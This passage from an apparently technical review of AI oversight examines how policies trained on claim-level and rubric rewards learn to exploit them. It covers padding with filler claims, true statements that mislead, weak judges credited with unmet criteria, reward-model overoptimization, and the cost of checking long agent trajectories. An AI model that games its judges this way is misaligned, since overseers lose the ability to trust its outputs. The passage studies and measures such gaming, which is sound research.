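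An all-or-nothing reward also has a weakness on long outputs, because a bus report with one error in 40 claims earns the same zero as one that is wrong throughout. A policy that never writes a flawless report therefore gets no signal about which of its attempts are better. On biographies, the trained model's answers shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, although the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). When the Washington team weakened the penalty for drifting away from the original model, the policy's answers became even shorter and were uninformative.

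Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of five factuality methods, three of which use claim-level scores. They then used each method to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. Apart from one result that was an artefact of one-sentence answers, the only significant improvement over the untrained model was the Meta method's gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after filtering out irrelevant claims.

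This doesn't refute the Meta result, because Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the published training steps, updated only a small add-on to the model's weights, and trained each method once. The Washington team, working independently with a different model, also cut unsupported claims by about 21 points using a VeriScore reward. The results suggest that long training on claim-level rewards can produce large but fragile gains on automatic claim checks. The benefit to readers is less clear, since neither team had people check the answers' facts.

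### Rubrics

An answer to a medical question can contain no false claims and still omit what the patient needed. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI had GPT-4o and o3-mini use reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, half medical and half scientific. The average rubric had 7.5 criteria, which the models labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one essential criterion is that the answer recommends a particular dose of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

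The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately, making about 7.5 checks per answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In the other, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The single-score version did better overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

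A smaller experiment on HealthBench makes it possible to separate the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric and a reference answer each add about 8 points alone, and together they add 12. Listing criteria therefore helps even when the judge already has good information. This is better evidence for decomposition than the factuality results. Rubrics written by human experts scored 34.8, about the same as the best synthetic ones.

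It is a weak form of decomposition, though, because the single-score method never checks a criterion in isolation. Several later systems also grade every criterion in one call. This saves money but loses the separate contexts that made factored decomposition resistant to misleading cues in Anthropic's 2023 experiment.

Rubric rewards have since spread to other long outputs. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses them for research reports, with rubrics that evolve during training. It also tells the model to attach a search result to every non-trivial claim, which makes the evidence easier for an overseer to find. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses several reward components to train a model to write very long texts, but its developers acknowledge that their reward model doesn't cover fine-grained factuality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that got better results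 by combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either alone.

### Padding, and truths that mislead

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". A splitter can divide this into one claim for each state, or keep going until it reaches "California exists". If all claims carry equal weight, a policy can increase its reward by writing sentences that yield many easy claims.

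Amatya and colleagues call a true statement that doesn't address the question a *filler claim*. For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained at least one, and the Meta reward rose with the number of filler claims. Filtering them out lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points, but some of that drop comes from the filter's mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims that could be compared with their shared verdict, the filter was right about 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Adding a relevance filter to the reward would discourage padding, but at that error rate it would also penalize useful detail.

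A harder problem is a report whose claims are all true but whose overall message is false. Suppose the bus report states that the electric buses travel 250 kilometres on a charge in mild weather, that the city's longest daily route is 200 kilometres, and that electricity costs less than diesel. A checker passes all three claims. But if the buses lose a quarter of their range in freezing weather, they can travel only about 188 kilometres in winter, too little for the longest route. Claim checking can't detect that the report leaves this out.

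Company accounts can also mislead without stating anything false. Annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026) looked for passages that mislead investors this way, such as one that credits growth to customer demand but omits that the company was booking revenue too early. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among several models, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many facts survive. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this problem as a limit of those methods, because readers infer more than the claims strictly imply.

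These works show that the measure has a blind spot, but nobody seems to have tested whether training on claim-level rewards makes policies exploit it more. One remedy would be to restore the top level of the task decomposition. After checking the claims, the overseer would ask what a reader will conclude from the report and whether that conclusion is true, which an average of 40 verdicts can't show.

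### Errors that training finds

A checker can do harm by rejecting true claims as well as by accepting false ones, because the policy learns to leave out the true claims it rejects. In the hand-labelled sample, Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If its search finds no support for a true claim, VeriScore gives that claim the same label as a false one. A reward based on VeriScore therefore discourages true but obscure statements. This may be why the Washington team's check, which penalises only contradictions, did comparatively well.

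Those figures describe a checker on fixed answers. During training, the policy changes in response to the checker, and the errors grow. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two checkers, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models whether the policy had met the criteria that its checker newly marked as satisfied. Their *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

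| Checker used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the reward kept rising long after real improvement had stopped. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They often credited an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, such as a bus report that had to compare fuel and depot costs but covered only fuel. They also credited content that an answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

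*Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both in training and in the final HealthBench scoring, so some of the 31% gain may come from the model learning to exploit that judge. The gain on multiple-choice questions is harder to explain that way, because those questions have fixed answers.

A better checker helps a great deal. For arithmetic claims, the checker can be a program. *SoK* describes one that tested financial claims against filed accounts and accepted none of 600 false ones, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. Reducing the number of searches can make a checker worse. *EAVer* (2026) describes a checker that groups claims about the same person or thing and searches only if it is unsure of at least one claim in the group. If it is confident in all of them, a false claim can pass without a search.

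Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to tell when to stop training. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's demands. With the weak checker, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the point where quality peaked according to the three outside judges, so a developer could use the stall as a warning without needing those judges.

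### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect checker can only apply the criteria it is given. After medical training with the strong checker, three judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same judges to compare the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

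The rubrics probably contributed to the decline. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to faults it should avoid. Faults are harder to list. A rubric can easily require a bus report to mention depots, but nobody can list every way the report might be bloated or subtly wrong. Synthetic rubrics don't handle faults well. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing all the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. The evidence that unbalanced rubrics cause the decline is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest experiments that add targeted negative criteria.

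Who writes the criteria also matters. If the policy or a similar model writes the rubric, the rubric is likely to omit facts the policy hasn't learned. For example, a model without the information that electric buses need new depots won't write a criterion for mentioning them. Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics without reference answers. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter relative of the policy led to a HealthBench score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for rubrics from GPT-4o. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with a reference answer led to 35.9%. The gap is modest, but HealthBench only covers criteria its physicians thought to include.

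*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately bases its reward on verified knowledge that the original model can already express, so training needs no live searches. The reward combines a truthfulness score with coverage of a checklist of facts, which counters the incentive to say less. This should make the policy better at stating what it knows, but the checklist can't include anything the original model didn't know.

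Several groups have proposed ways to prevent or detect the gaming of rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes a random subset of criteria at every training step, so the policy isn't trained against one fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit each one, and tests whether an automated agent can identify that point from training logs.

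*Rubric Dropout* measures success by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family and counting the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This count measures how far the policy has learned to exploit the training judge. But because both judges grade against criteria, the comparison can miss an answer that meets every criterion and is still worse than the original model's. Judges without a rubric can catch that, but then the final check no longer uses the decomposition.

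## How much can the overseer cost before training stops being competitive?

The claim checks and rubrics that developers use today are cheap enough to run on every training output. A deeper tree with a stronger model at each node may not be. To see what a developer can afford, count compute in units of what the policy spends on producing one output. A full evaluation costs k units, where k is the *cost ratio*, and the overseer evaluates a share f of the outputs, the *evaluation fraction*. The average training output then costs

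1 + kf

| Share of outputs evaluated (f) | Cost per output, k = 10 | Cost per output, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every output) | 11 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1.001 | 1.1 |

The cost doubles when f equals 1/k. If each of the 161 calls in the bus-report tree costs as much as writing the report, k is 161, and grading one report in 161 doubles the cost. Many of the calls would cost less, since a verdict on one claim is short. Checking only some branches of the tree would lower k further, and k also changes when the policy reasons for longer.

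The formula leaves out gradient computation, which turns rewards into changes to the model's weights. Every developer has to do this step, so including it reduces the overseer's share of the total. If this step takes 2 units per output, training takes 3 units per output with a reward that needs no compute and 4 with k = 10 and f = 0.1, which is a third more instead of twice as much.

### Dai's question to Christiano

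Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 amplification paper, how training with an expensive overseer could stay competitive when other developers' reward functions would surely be cheaper to run. Christiano replied that the overseer has to run rarely enough to make up for its expense. If it is ten times as expensive as the policy, it has to evaluate less than a tenth of what the policy produces. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be very small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

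Dai also doubted whether a policy that rarely sees a reward could compete with one that always does. He asked why Christiano needed reinforcement learning at all. Developers usually choose it because nobody can demonstrate the task, because judging takes less work than demonstrating, or because they want the policy to outperform the demonstrators. Dai thought none of these reasons applied, since the amplified overseer could demonstrate the task at the level the policy was meant to reach.

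That argument holds when the tree can write the answer itself but fails when the tree can only judge one, and Ought switched to factored evaluation largely to handle tasks of the second kind. The gains from reinforcement learning since late 2024 also make giving it up look like a bigger loss than it did when the two men discussed it. But most of those gains came from rewards that a program could check, so they don't show how much a policy would improve from training on a tree's grades.

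Dai's last doubt concerned what the policy learns internally. A policy trained on a simple reward might learn to predict that reward accurately and search for actions that score well. But a policy can't contain an accurate copy of an overseer that takes ten times as much compute to run, so it might use much of its capacity on a rough model of the overseer and have less left for considering candidate actions. The formula 1 + kf doesn't include this effect, because a developer could pay the whole training bill and still get a weaker model. Nobody seems to have measured it. The effect may be small, since a student can learn to write good essays without being able to reproduce an examiner's deliberations, but the argument doesn't depend on any particular tree and is hard to dismiss.

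### Learning from outputs that nobody evaluates

If the policy learns only from evaluated outputs, lowering f saves nothing, because the unevaluated outputs are wasted and each useful example takes at least 1 + k units whatever f is. (After deployment, outputs are generated for users anyway, so a developer can audit a random sample without generating anything extra.) Christiano's answer therefore relies on *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the policy acts in many episodes and observes its reward in only a few, but must do well in all of them. The episodes without observed rewards can still teach it which situations come up and what its actions lead to.

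The most common way to use them is to have a reward model grade them in the overseer's place. If one prediction costs r units, the average output costs

1 + kf + (1 − f)r

With k = 1,000, f = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the total is 2.1 units. If the reward model takes as much compute to run as the policy (r = 1), the total is 3. The total can't fall below about 1 + r, however rarely the tree runs, because the reward model runs on every output. Using a larger, more accurate reward model raises this minimum.

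The best-known early demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), of which Christiano was also first author. People chose the better behaviour in pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the policy trained on its predictions, and people compared new clips from the policy as training continued. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy learned a great deal in most of them, but in Space Invaders and Breakout even training with error-free simulated feedback never matched training on the true reward.

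DeepMind researchers later applied the idea to policies that learn only from stored data. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), a reward model trained on a few annotations brought a simulated robot arm close to the performance it reached with the true reward. An imperfect reward model was enough to produce a useful policy. In both projects, though, a person could see at a glance whether the behaviour was good. A bus report needs a tree because a person can't judge it that quickly.

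A developer can also get more out of each evaluation by reusing it, as Christiano and colleagues did with each stored answer in 2018. Reward models seem to benefit less from reuse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that training a reward model on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve the resulting policy, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

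### Choosing which outputs to evaluate

In the simplest scheme, the developer evaluates a random sample of the policy's outputs. If the policy can't predict which outputs the overseer will check, it has the same incentive to do well on all of them. Christiano has described overseeing planning systems this way, with AI supervisors helping to judge a random set of the planner's decisions.

Random sampling works badly for rare, serious errors. Suppose one bus report in 10,000 recommends a dangerous charging layout. A run of 100,000 reports would contain about ten of these, and a developer who evaluates 1% of reports would probably see none of them. Oversampling can help: the developer evaluates more of the high-stakes cases and scales down the reward from each so that they don't count too much overall. But the developer has to know in advance which cases are high-stakes, and may not have thought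 of charging layouts.

*Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, a website that explained alignment research, recommends directing human attention to the cases likely to be most informative. The 2017 project tried this by training several reward models and asking people about the clips where the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this made the results worse. Disagreement is also a poor way to find errors that all the models share, and a policy is likely to find those errors during training.

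### What a cheap stand-in loses

Another alignment researcher objected to Christiano's plan because a few evaluations may not be enough to identify the true reward. The policy would then learn to satisfy a reward that merely agrees with the overseer on the evaluated cases. Experiments have since measured how this happens.

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how policies trained against a reward model fare under the human judgement it is meant to predict. Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so they used the scores of a large reward model instead and called these the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the small models using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With both methods, the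 gold reward rose at first and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising.

They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and d is its square root, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

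Here α describes the initial gain, β describes how fast errors in the reward model reduce it, and both depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the policy is worse than when training began. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, although one might expect the larger to find the reward model's errors sooner. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early, limiting the damage without improving the best result available.

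Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons and finds that the same formula describes the rise and fall in their performance, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward.

These studies left open how many evaluations a developer needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the clearest answer so far. They model each possible answer as having a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons, and a proportion p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

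σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A developer wastes the evaluations by barely changing the policy, but runs out of information and begins to optimise errors by changing it a lot. According to the formula, K should grow in step with log(pM), which for best-of-n means choosing among roughly as many candidates as there are comparisons relevant to the prompt.

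This is mostly good news for an expensive overseer. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, cutting the comparisons from a million to a thousand lowers the limit by a little under 30% (taking p as 1). The objection is therefore correct that having too few evaluations limits how far training can go, but most of the achievable gain comes early. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the formula closely fitted the best gains. For their smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but either curve implies steeply diminishing returns.

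The result still held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, but it doesn't apply to an overseer that makes the same mistake every time, as a tree does if none of its leaves covers depots. Training on more evaluations by such a tree only reproduces the mistake more accurately. Aouad and colleagues also selected among or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, which can find answers that the original policy would almost never write.

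Recent work on fixed verifiers suggests that this difference matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) systematically degrades verifiers instead of adding random errors, and compares them with an exact measure of whether each step was right. It concludes that whether training tolerates a noisy verifier depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between outputs and how robust the training algorithm is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours an answer that fools the verifier over a correct answer with the same reward. The rubric experiments at Scale AI also support this, and policy size didn't change the outcome there either. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak checker on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

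### What judges cost in current training

Current systems mostly do the opposite of what Christiano proposed. They evaluate every output, so f is 1, and they keep k small. The size of k depends on how the judge works. *EvoLM* (2026) compares several methods by the number of judgements they need for N answers to one question. A judge that gives each answer a single score makes N judgements, one that checks R criteria separately makes N × R, and another method needs N² calls. With eight answers and ten criteria, the totals are 8, 80 and 64 respectively.

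Separate checks are especially expensive for long outputs, because the judge has to read the whole output every time. *RubricEM* (2026) describes a training run that used 10,368 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. For each batch of 256 outputs, the run makes 32 calls to write rubrics and 256 scoring calls, each of which returns all the scores for one output. This cuts the judge's cost by an estimated 60 to 70% compared with separate scoring.

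The most detailed prices come from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, who measured the cost of grading answers to medical questions:

| Judge | Calls per answer | Tokens per answer | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one criterion per call | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 |
| GPT-5.5, one criterion per call | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 |
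| Gemma 4 31B, up to three criteria per call | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B, up to three criteria per call | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, up to three criteria per call | 4.3 | 6,157 | $0.08 |

At these prices, grading 96,000 answers, roughly the number in one of their training runs, would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with the smaller Gemma model. Opus used only about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from its higher price per token. On their own hardware, grading the whole run with the smaller Gemma model would take about 14 H100-hours.

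Plesner and colleagues trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters with a dozen such judges, and had three leading models score the results. Policies trained with the smaller Gemma model as judge scored, on average, within about one point out of 100 of those trained with the best judge tested. A judge's agreement with the leading models imperfectly predicted how well its policies scored. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but on one set of medical questions the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 37 and the one trained with Grok scored 46. Training with the weakest judge made the smallest policy worse.

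The experiment doesn't show how training with cheap judges compares to training with expensive ones, because the expensive judges cost too much to use for training a policy. The runs also lasted only about 100 steps. In the Scale AI experiments, the policy trained with the weak checker didn't start to get worse until after step 200. The two set-ups differ, but a short run could easily end before a similar decline appears.

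The cheap judges cost less partly because they are much smaller than leading models. A judge as strong as the frontier policy being trained costs about as much per token as the policy, so a dozen calls per answer could bring k close to 10. Weaker judges don't remove the need for trusted evaluations. Plesner and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no stronger than the system it grades can at most halve the number of trusted labels an evaluation needs.

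Two smaller projects report how judges affect the compute used by a whole training run, gradient computation included. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training took 8.8 hours on four chips without a judge and 11.7 hours on five chips with a 117-billion-parameter judge, which is a third more time and about two thirds more compute. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check claims by asking subquestions, needed 240 GPU-hours with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 48 with a set of tiny trained judges. With the tiny judges, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on familiar kinds of claim and by roughly one point on unfamiliar ones. No leading laboratory seems to have published the share of its reinforcement-learning compute that goes to judges.

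None of these judges resembles a deep tree. Suppose a developer ran such a tree on a few outputs and trained a reward model on the results. The reward model needs a certain number of evaluations, so in a larger training run the tree would evaluate a smaller share of the outputs, and the cost per output would be lower. If the reward model needs 2,000 comparisons, the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, the tree must evaluate 4,000 outputs, two for each comparison. In a run of 96,000 outputs, those evaluations would raise the cost per output to 1.4 units with k = 10, 7.7 with k = 161 and 43 with k = 1,000, before counting the reward model. In a run of 10 million outputs, the cost would be only 1.4 units even with k = 1,000. Very expensive overseers are therefore more practical in large runs, provided that evaluations from early in the run still help later, when the policy behaves differently.

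### Paying once, and waiting

The developer pays all of these costs once per model, during training. For example, running the tree in training costs 1.61 million units, which adds only 0.016 units per report when spread over 100 million users' reports. Several training runs can also share a judge that is trained once. Training the tiny judges in *DecomposeRL* took about 24 H100-hours, and *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a cost of $340 to $690 for training a judge with 8 billion parameters.

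A lab racing its rivals may care more about delay than about cost. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, reports that, apart from running the agent and its environment, most of the training overhead was time spent waiting for the judge's verdicts, so the project tested starting the judge before the agent had finished its task. A deep decomposition tree would make the wait longer. The 2017 project avoided most of the waiting by letting the policy keep training on the current reward model while people compared older clips. A developer could run a tree the same way, but the grades would always describe a slightly earlier policy.

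## How does the cost of checking grow with the length of the reasoning?

So far the bus policy has written its report in one pass. Suppose the city instead asks it to plan the whole switch to electric buses, and it works as an agent, taking 1,000 steps to look up prices, run calculations and write files. The full sequence of its reasoning and actions is a *trajectory*. An overseer that reads only the finished plan does about the same amount of work whether the agent took 100 steps or 10,000, but an overseer that checks every step does more work as the trajectory gets longer.

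### Linear and quadratic checks

If the policy uses 1 unit of compute per step and the overseer uses c units to check each step separately, a trajectory of n steps takes n units to produce and cn units to check. Both grow linearly with length, so the ratio k of checking compute to policy compute is c at any length.

A tree that summarises the verdicts costs slightly more. In groups of ten, 1,000 verdicts lead to 100 summaries, then 10, then 1, which makes 1,111 calls. With groups of b, the number of calls stays below

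n · b / (b − 1)

which is never more than twice the number of steps.

Both counts assume that a checker can judge a step without the rest of the trajectory. Suppose the agent notes at step 40 that a depot's grid connection supplies 2 megawatts, and at step 700 schedules 30 buses to charge there at once at 100 kilowatts each, which needs 3 megawatts. Each step looks fine alone, so a checker has to compare them to see the problem. If any two steps may conflict, a full check requires comparing all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

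| What the overseer checks | Calls for 1,000 steps | Calls for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Each step, then summaries in groups of ten | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| Every pair of steps | 499,500 | 49,995,000 |

If a checker compares every pair of steps in an n-step trajectory, checking takes k = c(n − 1)/2 times as much work as producing the trajectory, where c is the work of comparing two steps relative to producing one. This means k grows with the trajectory's length. If comparing two steps takes as much work as producing one, k is about 500 at 1,000 steps and 5,000 at 10,000. Some conflicts appear only when three steps are compared together, and 1,000 steps contain about 166 million triples.

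Comparing every pair of steps is impractical, but the ways to catch these conflicts with less computation all have drawbacks. The overseer can show each checker the trajectory up to the step in question. That takes only 1,000 calls, but each call reads 500 steps on average, so the total amount of reading is still quadratic, though reusing the processing of text that the calls share would reduce the computation. One model can instead read everything in a single pass and label each step, which takes much less computation but loses the protection of separate contexts. The developer can also require the policy to list the earlier steps that each new step relies on. With three citations per step, the check needs 3,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. However, it fails when the policy overlooks a dependency, as in the depot example, where step 700 ignores step 40.

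### How long models now work on one task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% *time horizon*, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, partly because its test suite contains relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, as METR (2026) had acknowledged in January.

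*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

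Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but a checker reviews individual steps. If an agent took one step per minute of human time, a 16-hour task would produce 960 steps. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot, tasks ten times as long would be within reach in a little over a year. The 1,000-step and 10,000-step cases are therefore reasonable to plan for, though the rate of one step per minute is only an assumption.

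The horizon estimates are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that doubling times change by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

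Agents also succeed less often on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

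That gap matters a lot for forecasts of what AI can do, but it does little to reduce the overseer's work. An agent that fails at an eight-hour task may still produce a trajectory of hundreds of steps, and during training a developer has to grade failures as well as successes.

### Small error rates on long trajectories

Cost is only half of the difficulty. Suppose a check wrongly rejects a sound step at rate e, the errors are independent, and a trajectory passes only if every step does. A sound trajectory of n steps then passes with probability

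(1 − e)^n

| Rate of wrongly rejecting a sound step (e) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

This calculation gave a 40-claim report a 45% chance of passing, and the chance is far lower for longer trajectories. To pass 90% of sound trajectories with 10,000 steps, a checker could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 95,000. At the error rate behind the 45% figure, nearly every trajectory of that length would earn zero in training. All-or-nothing rewards already have this problem with long reports.

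Taking a majority vote over repeated checks helps a lot if their errors are independent. If one check wrongly rejects a sound step at rate e, a majority of three does so at rate 3e² − 2e³, which is about three in a million when e is 0.1%. About 97% of sound 10,000-step trajectories would then pass, with three times as many checks. Rechecking only rejected steps takes far fewer calls, because 1,000 sound steps produce about one rejection, which needs two more calls. But a flawed step that passes its first check is never rechecked. If a single check misses 30% of flawed steps, a majority vote on every step misses about 22%, while rechecking only rejected steps misses about 36%.

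Copies of one model reading the same step will often make the same mistake, though. If a tenth of the wrongful rejections recur in every vote, then e, the rate of wrongful rejection per step, can't fall below 0.01%. At most 37% of sound 10,000-step trajectories would then pass, however many votes the overseer takes.

A softer rule, such as rewarding the share of steps that pass, requires no extra checking. One wrongful rejection among 1,000 steps then lowers the reward by a thousandth, but so does one real error, even the one that overloads the depot's grid connection. Tolerating a few rejections has the same weakness. With e at 0.1%, a rule that allows three rejections in 1,000 steps passes 98% of sound trajectories, but it also passes 92% of trajectories with a single flawed step, even when the checker correctly rejects that step.

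Weighting the steps by importance would solve this if the overseer could tell which ones were important. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the designers choose which kinds of claim count. They train a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can pick out the claims, check each against a rule or a solver's output, and add up the weighted scores. These checks take little compute, need no judge model and make few random errors. They work only where rules or solvers can settle the claims, which excludes most of what the bus agent does.

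### How well models find mistakes

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made the idea of training a model to grade each step prominent. On mathematics problems, it compared *process reward models*, trained on a label for every step, with reward models trained on one label for the whole solution. Each model picked the best of 500 candidate solutions to a problem, and those trained on step labels did significantly better regardless of the amount of data. The experiment showed that step labels are useful for ranking solutions, which is easier than reliably finding a mistake.

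*ProcessBench* (2024) tests the harder skill of finding the earliest wrong step in a worked solution, or concluding that there is none. It uses only the earliest error because people can disagree about whether a later step is wrong if it follows correctly from a false premise. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 3,400 cases, mostly competition problems, and existing process reward models did poorly on the harder ones. They often did worse than general models simply prompted to criticise each step.

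Step labels from people or strong models still seem hard to replace. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method improved on an ordinary process reward model, but an older model with much more step-level supervision had the best overall score on ProcessBench. A model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

Long reasoning complicates checking because a model may try an approach, abandon it and try another. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 samples that average 4,418 tokens, with the longest at about 13,000. Annotators divided each sample into sections and recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful and whether it changed strategy. An overseer that rejects every trajectory with a flawed section would penalise a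 model for exploring an idea and then correctly dropping it.

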